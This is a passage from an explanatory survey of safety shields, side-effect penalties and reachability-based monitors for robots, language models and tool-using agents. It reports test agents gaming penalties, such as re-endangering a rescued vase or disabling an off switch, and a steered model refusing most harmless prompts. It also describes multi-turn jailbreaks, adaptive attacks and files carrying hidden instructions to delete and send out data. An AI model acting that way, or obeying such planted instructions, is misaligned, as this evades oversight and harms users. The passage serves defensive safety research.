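Observations can reveal that the model is wrong. *A General Safety Framework for Learning-Based Control in Uncertain Robotic Systems* (2019) describes a shield that also intervenes when new observations reduce confidence in its safety guarantee. In an experiment, a quadrotor learned to fly without crashing, although the safety analysis treated it as a moving point. When the researchers introduced a strong disturbance during flight, the quadrotor retreated.

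### A shield for continuous actions

A shield for a finite game can list the allowed actions in each state, but a robot that can turn by any angle has infinitely many possible actions. In *Realizable Continuous-Space Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Kim, Corsi and colleagues (2025) write the shield as a set of formulas instead. Their robot has to reach a target in an unknown room and detects obstacles only with laser beams that measure distance in fixed directions. In each round it turns by some angle and then moves some distance.

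Some of the formulas prevent collisions. For instance, the robot must not turn right if a beam shows an obstacle closer than a threshold, and it must never move farther than the free space ahead. A robot that follows only these rules may shuffle back and forth in front of an obstacle, so another rule forbids repeating a recent action in the same place.

The rules could together forbid every action, so before the robot starts, a program checks whether the specification is *realizable*, meaning that at least one action is permitted for every possible sensor reading and memory of recent actions. Tests are a poor substitute for this check. With one setting of the repetition rule, the shield always found a permitted action in 500 test episodes, but the program proved that there were situations in which no action would be permitted.

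When the agent proposes a forbidden action, a solver computes a permitted one. It can also look for the permitted turn closest to the proposed one. The table shows the percentage of runs that reached the target, followed by the percentage that ended in a collision. The blind agent is a trained agent without its laser readings.

| Shield | Trained agent | Blind agent |
|---|---|---|
| None | 87 / 3 | 22 / 78 |
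| Collision rules | 87 / 0 | 40 / 0 |
| Collision and repetition rules | 90 / 0 | 47 / 1 |
| The same, with the closest permitted turn | 92 / 0 | 69 / 1 |

The few remaining collisions happened because obstacles can fit between the laser beams, and Kim and colleagues say that more beams would prevent them. In a second test, four agents that could see everything had to cross a space without coming too close to one another. The shield reduced the share of runs with collisions from 35–49% to zero.

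These rules check only one round ahead, which is enough for a robot that can stop at once. As long as it hasn't collided, it can stand still, so physical distance is a sufficient measure of its safety. The rules would fail for the car at the start of this section, which has 50 metres of free space and would travel only 15 in the next half second, because they ignore its braking distance. Its shield would have to include that distance in the formula or use a safety value that already accounts for it. Kim and colleagues' solver also can't yet find replacement actions in real time, which is another obstacle for a fast vehicle.

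## What if nobody can list the unsafe states?

Every measure so far starts from a set of unsafe states that someone has written down. Listing these states is easy when the danger is a wall or a cliff edge. It takes more work when a rule depends on what happened earlier, and it may be impossible when a robot has to avoid doing harm in a house full of things its engineers have never seen.

### Rules about the past

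Suppose a cleaning robot moves between a hall, a sickroom A and a kitchen B, and must never enter B after it has been in A. As in the earlier example of the alarm, the state has to include what happened before. A *safety automaton*, like the one for the water tank's valve, keeps track of this. It is a small machine that follows the play and changes state when something relevant to the rule happens. Here it needs two states, "has not been in A" and "has been in A", and it switches to the latter for good when the robot enters A. Pairing each room with each state of the automaton gives an ordinary set of states:

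| Room | Robot has not been in A | Robot has been in A |
|---|---|---|
| Hall | allowed | allowed |
| A | cannot occur | allowed |
| B | allowed | unsafe |

Hsain and Almuhammadi use a general version, in which breaking the rule sends the automaton into a rejecting state that it can never leave. The unsafe states are then all the pairs that contain a rejecting state.

The usual attractor computation works on these pairs. Suppose someone can push the robot from the hall into the kitchen whatever the robot does, but the robot can stay in A as long as it likes. The hall is harmless until the robot visits A, but after that the robot can be forced to break the rule from there, so a shield has to keep the robot in A once it arrives. Each extra rule can multiply the number of states, and ten independent rules of this kind need up to 1,024 copies of each room.

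### What the list leaves out

An automaton can express a complicated rule, but someone still has to think of the rule. If the engineers forget to mark X as unsafe in the cliff example, the backward computation starts with an empty set and never adds a state to it. Every state is then in the winning region with an infinite robustness value, so the shield blocks no actions.

An incomplete list of unsafe states is harder to notice than an empty one. If a robot's list contains only collisions with people, the robot can be 100 rounds from the nearest unsafe state while breaking a vase in every round. The distance is computed correctly, but it measures only how far the robot is from colliding with a person.

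### Penalising lost options

One response is to stop listing harms and discourage the agent from closing off possibilities. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, proposed a penalty based on the states that the agent can still reach. They define the reachability of state $y$ from state $x$ as

$$R(x;y) = \max_{\pi}\ \mathbb{E}\big[\gamma_r^{N_\pi(x;y)}\big],$$

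where $N_\pi(x;y)$ is the number of steps that policy $\pi$ takes to get from $x$ to $y$. If $\gamma_r$ is 1, this is the highest probability of ever getting there. A smaller $\gamma_r$ also counts delays as a loss.

The *relative reachability* penalty compares the current state $s$ with a *baseline* state $s'$, such as the state in which the agent started:

$$d(s;s') = \frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{y \in S} \max\big(R(s';y) - R(s;y),\ 0\big).$$

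The penalty $d$ is the average loss of reachability over all states. The agent receives its ordinary reward minus $\beta d$, where $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. A large enough reward can outweigh the penalty, so the agent may still make some states unreachable, for example by breaking eggs to make an omelette.

For example, a room with two squares and one vase has four states, because the robot can be on either square and the vase can be intact or broken. The robot can reach all four while the vase is intact, but only two after breaking it. With $\gamma_r = 1$, two of the four terms in the sum are therefore 1, and the penalty is 2/4 = 0.5. If $\beta = 10$, the robot loses at least 5 points by breaking the vase, so a shortcut that saves one point isn't worth it.

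An older measure, *unreachability*, checks only whether the agent can return to the baseline. It gives the maximum penalty for any irreversible change, so an agent that has broken one vase has no reason to spare the others. In a room with at least ten vases, the two measures compare like this:

| Vases broken | Unreachability | Relative reachability |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.75 |
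| 10 | 1 | 0.999 |

Relative reachability is better here, but its formula counts combinations of broken and intact vases rather than individual vases, so each broken vase adds only half as much to the penalty as the one before. The tenth adds about 0.001.

Krakovna and colleagues tested the measures in small grid worlds. In one, a box blocks the way to the goal. The shortest route pushes the box into a corner, where it gets stuck permanently, while a longer route pushes it aside and leaves more states reachable. Both routes involve an irreversible move, so unreachability penalised them equally and the agent took the shortest one. With relative reachability, the agent took the longer route.

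### Compared with what?

The choice of baseline can give the agent bad incentives. In another test, a dish of sushi travels along a conveyor belt towards a hungry customer. Eating it is irreversible, so an agent whose baseline is the starting state receives a penalty for a change it didn't cause. With this baseline and a relative reachability penalty, the agent took the sushi off the belt before the customer could eat it.

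We could instead compare the current state with what would have happened if the agent had never acted. The customer then gets the sushi, but this baseline causes a different problem when the agent's task is to rescue a vase from a belt that would carry it to destruction. The vase breaks in the baseline, so rescuing it counts as a deviation. With $\gamma_r$ below 1, the agent collected its reward for the rescue and then put the vase back on the belt. It left the vase off the belt when $\gamma_r = 1$ and only losses were penalized, because it could still reach every state.

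The proposed fix, the *stepwise inaction baseline*, compares the result of the latest action with the result of doing nothing for that one step. The agent is penalized once for each change, so it gains nothing by undoing a rescue later. To catch delayed effects, such as a vase that breaks two steps after the agent puts it on a belt, the method also simulates what would happen from each of the two states if the agent then did nothing. Relative reachability with this baseline worked well in all three tests.

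However, doing nothing is not always a harmless baseline. Krakovna and colleagues give the example of an agent driving on a winding road. If it did nothing, the car would crash, so the agent gets no penalty for spilling coffee in the car.

The formula also gives every state the same weight, including states nobody cares about. Suppose a room contains one vase and two old flyers. Throwing away both flyers for good incurs a penalty of 0.75, while breaking the vase incurs only 0.5. Krakovna and colleagues suggest weighting the states, perhaps with weights learned from human feedback, but then people again have to indicate what matters.

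Reversible harm can also go unpenalized. If a robot locks its owner out of the bedroom and keeps the key, the robot can still reach every state, so with $\gamma_r = 1$ the penalty is 0.

In 2019 Alexander Turner and others generalised the idea to *attainable utility*, which measures how much an action changes the reward the agent could earn under each of a set of other goals. A revised version of the 2018 paper found that attainable utility did about as well as relative reachability. It also found that, with a baseline in which the agent never acts, versions of both measures that penalised only losses let the agent disable an off switch. Penalising gains as well prevented this, but it can discourage improvements.

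These tests show which incentives each design creates, but they are weak evidence that the penalty would prevent harms nobody foresaw. The researchers chose $\beta$ by trying eight values and keeping the one that scored best on the designer's true preferences, which were hidden from the agent. Calculating that score requires already knowing what the harms are. The exact measure compares all pairs of states, which is practical only in very small worlds.

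### Learning the boundary from examples

People can often recognise a harm they can't define. They can label examples as safe or unsafe and train a classifier on them. The classifier's score can replace the signed distance in the equation for the safety value. *When World Models Lie* (2026) describes robot safety filters that learn their failure states from labelled observations.

Karnik and Bansal (2025), in *Preemptive Detection and Steering of LLM Misalignment via Latent Reachability*, applied the method to language models. A language model writes one *token*, a word or part of a word, at a time. At each step it computes a long list of numbers, its *hidden state*, which serves here as the state of the system. The failure set comes from a classifier for offensive language trained on about 58 million tweets. If the classifier gives the text so far a probability $c$ of being offensive, the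 margin is $\ell = 0.5 - c$, and the value of hidden state $z_t$ is the lowest margin still to come:

$$V(z_t) = \min_{\tau \ge t} \ell(z_\tau).$$

The model always outputs its most likely next token, so the equation doesn't maximize over an agent's actions or minimize over an opponent's. The value is therefore a forecast of where the text is going rather than the solution to a game. A small neural network learns this value with the same discounted update used for robots.

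On one model, Llama2-7b, the monitor flagged 98% of the responses that turned out offensive and passed 75% of the others. If one response in ten were offensive, only about 30% of its alarms would be correct. Across five models, its first correct alarm came after 7 to 12 tokens on average.

When the value is too low, the method tries small random changes to the hidden state and keeps the one with the highest value. This prevented between 54% and 85% of offensive responses, depending on the model. The new text didn't always make sense. In one example, a passage about sexual violence became a question about how it would feel to be in the shoes of a snowstorm.

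The same classifier defined the failure set and judged the results, so these figures measure how well the method satisfies the classifier. A polite answer that recommends a fatal dose of a medicine would count as safe. Karnik and Bansal say their experiments don't cover some harms, including misinformation and encouragement of self-harm.

### A guarantee about a learned boundary

*BarrierSteer* (Tran, Verma and colleagues, 2026) uses labels for many kinds of harmful request to train a network $b$ to be positive on hidden states from safe responses and negative on those from unsafe ones. Every token position in an unsafe response counts as an unsafe example, even if only one sentence is harmful. While the model writes, the method makes the smallest change to the hidden state that stops $b$ from falling too fast near 0. Oh and colleagues similarly limited how quickly their walking robot's safety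 value could fall.

The table shows how often attackers obtained a harmful answer, first without the method and then with it. The training data also came from the nine standard attacks, but the test used different harmful requests. The adaptive attack optimises its prompts against the defended model.

| Model | Nine standard attacks | Adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 19.5% / 0.0% | 70% / 53% |
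| Ministral-8B | 51.2% / 0.8% | 74% / 20% |
| Llama2-7B | 6.1% / 1.3% | 72% / 2% |
| Qwen2-1.5B | 23.9% / 0.7% | 62% / 25% |

The adaptive attack is the more relevant test for an adversarial environment, and protection against it ranges from excellent to poor. Stronger steering improves protection but makes the model less useful. On Qwen2-1.5B, the strongest setting reduced the adaptive attack's success to about 3%, but the model then refused 77% of the harmless prompts in a test of excessive caution, compared with 29% at the normal setting. Its score on a general knowledge test fell from 56% to 38%.

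Tran and colleagues prove that their correction keeps the hidden state in the learned safe set, or moves it back towards that set, as long as a simple approximation of the next step holds. The theorem doesn't show that text generated from states in the set is harmless. They point out that this depends on whether the network has learned the right boundary.

Some evidence suggests that a learned boundary can cover harms missing from its labels. In a second experiment, Tran and colleagues trained 14 separate boundaries, each on one category of harm, and tested each on all 14 categories. On average, a single boundary reduced the rate of harmful answers from 22.8% to 4.7%, and all 14 together reduced it to 0.9%. Related harms therefore seem to share features in the hidden state, but the experiment didn't test harms unlike any of the 14.

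### Conversations as games

An attacker can also spread a harmful request over several messages. In an example from *Steering Dialogue Dynamics for Robustness against Multi-turn Jailbreaking Attacks* (Hu, Robey and Liu, 2025), a user asks about the appeal of heist films, then about their typical plots, and finally for a plan to carry out a heist. Here the user is the environment, and each round is a message and a reply.

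Hu and colleagues train one network to summarise the conversation as a state $x$ and another, $h(x,u)$, to predict whether message $u$ would lead to an unsafe reply. The labels come from a language model that scores past replies. A state is safe if

$$\max_{u}\ h(x,u) + \eta < 0,$$

where $u$ runs over every message the user might plausibly send next and $\eta$ is a safety margin. This is the environment's worst move again. A theorem guarantees that the conversation stays safe if the condition holds now and after every possible message.

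Nobody can check every message, so the training assumes that the messages in recorded attacks are the worst possible ones. A new type of attack breaks that assumption. *Certified Multi-Turn Robustness for LLM Safety via Compositional Bounds and Safety Persistence* (2026) avoids the problem by allowing the user only messages close to a reference message, a limit that a real attacker can ignore. *GenCtrl* (2026) samples inputs to estimate which outputs a dialogue can reach, and gives a statistical bound on the error. That bound, like those from test runs of robots, doesn't cover an attacker's unusual inputs.

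In *TRACE*, Miah, Anika and colleagues (2026) tested six earlier defences, including the one by Hu and colleagues, against seven attacks of this kind. Without a defence, the attacks succeeded 74.9% of the time on average, and the best of the six reduced this to 31.4%. Their own method trains the model to write out an innocent and a hostile interpretation of the whole conversation before it answers, and reduced the rate to 14.5%. The model had trained on five of the seven attacks, which may explain part of the improvement over the earlier defences.

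### Judging outcomes instead of words

When a language model acts in the world, engineers can define failure by what happens instead of by what the model writes. *From Refusal to Recovery* (Pandya, Bland and colleagues, 2025) does this for a shopping agent that must keep a cart within a $50 budget. The margin is the budget minus the cart's total. The agent can remove at most five items before checkout, so it can't bring a cart of ten $12 items within budget, because removing five still leaves $60.

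A small language model was trained to estimate the safety value from text descriptions and to propose a safe action when the value is too low. It kept seven of eight test carts within budget, compared with five for the same model without this training. In a driving simulation, it reached the goal safely in 77% of runs, while a controller with access to the exact state did so in 85%.

The driving test also shows why the value must look more than one action ahead. Pandya and colleagues trained another monitor to detect only whether the next action would cause a crash. Even when combined with a good recovery policy, this monitor often intervened too late. The value-based monitor recognised only 56% of the actions from which its recovery policy would fail to save the car. The method also needs a simulator that reports failures reliably.

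*Controller-Agnostic Runtime Safety Certificates for Tool-Using AI Agents via Data-Driven Robust Reachability* (Baheri and Wei, 2026) presents a method that needs only logs of past behaviour, but engineers must choose the facts that make up a state. In the paper's test, an agent works with files, and the state records whether the agent is in a protected directory, may write there, has received confirmation and has issued a destructive command. The engineers also list the possible results of each command. Where the logs contain too little data, the method assumes the worst of those results.

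The 4,000 logged episodes contained no harm. A shield based on the observed frequencies therefore certified a risk of zero, but an adversarial agent caused harm in every test. The robust shield blocked the harmful routes while forbidding only 4.2% of state-action pairs. Baheri and Wei tested it on seven agents, six of them based on language models, for 150 episodes each. In 39 of the 150, the first file the agent read contained hidden instructions to delete data and send it out. The worst agent caused harm in 84.7% of episodes without the shield, while none of the seven caused harm in 1,050 episodes with it.

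The method therefore handles harms that never appear in the logs, as long as the engineers have defined them. Logs can also reveal that the state is missing some facts. When Baheri and Wei removed the record of confirmation from the state, a statistical test detected that the results of commands now depended on something the state left out. No such test can find a harm the engineers failed to define, because the logs record what happened, not whether it was harmful. In this experiment, sending data counts as harmful only after a destructive command, so an agent that emailed a confidential file to a stranger without deleting anything would still satisfy the certificate.
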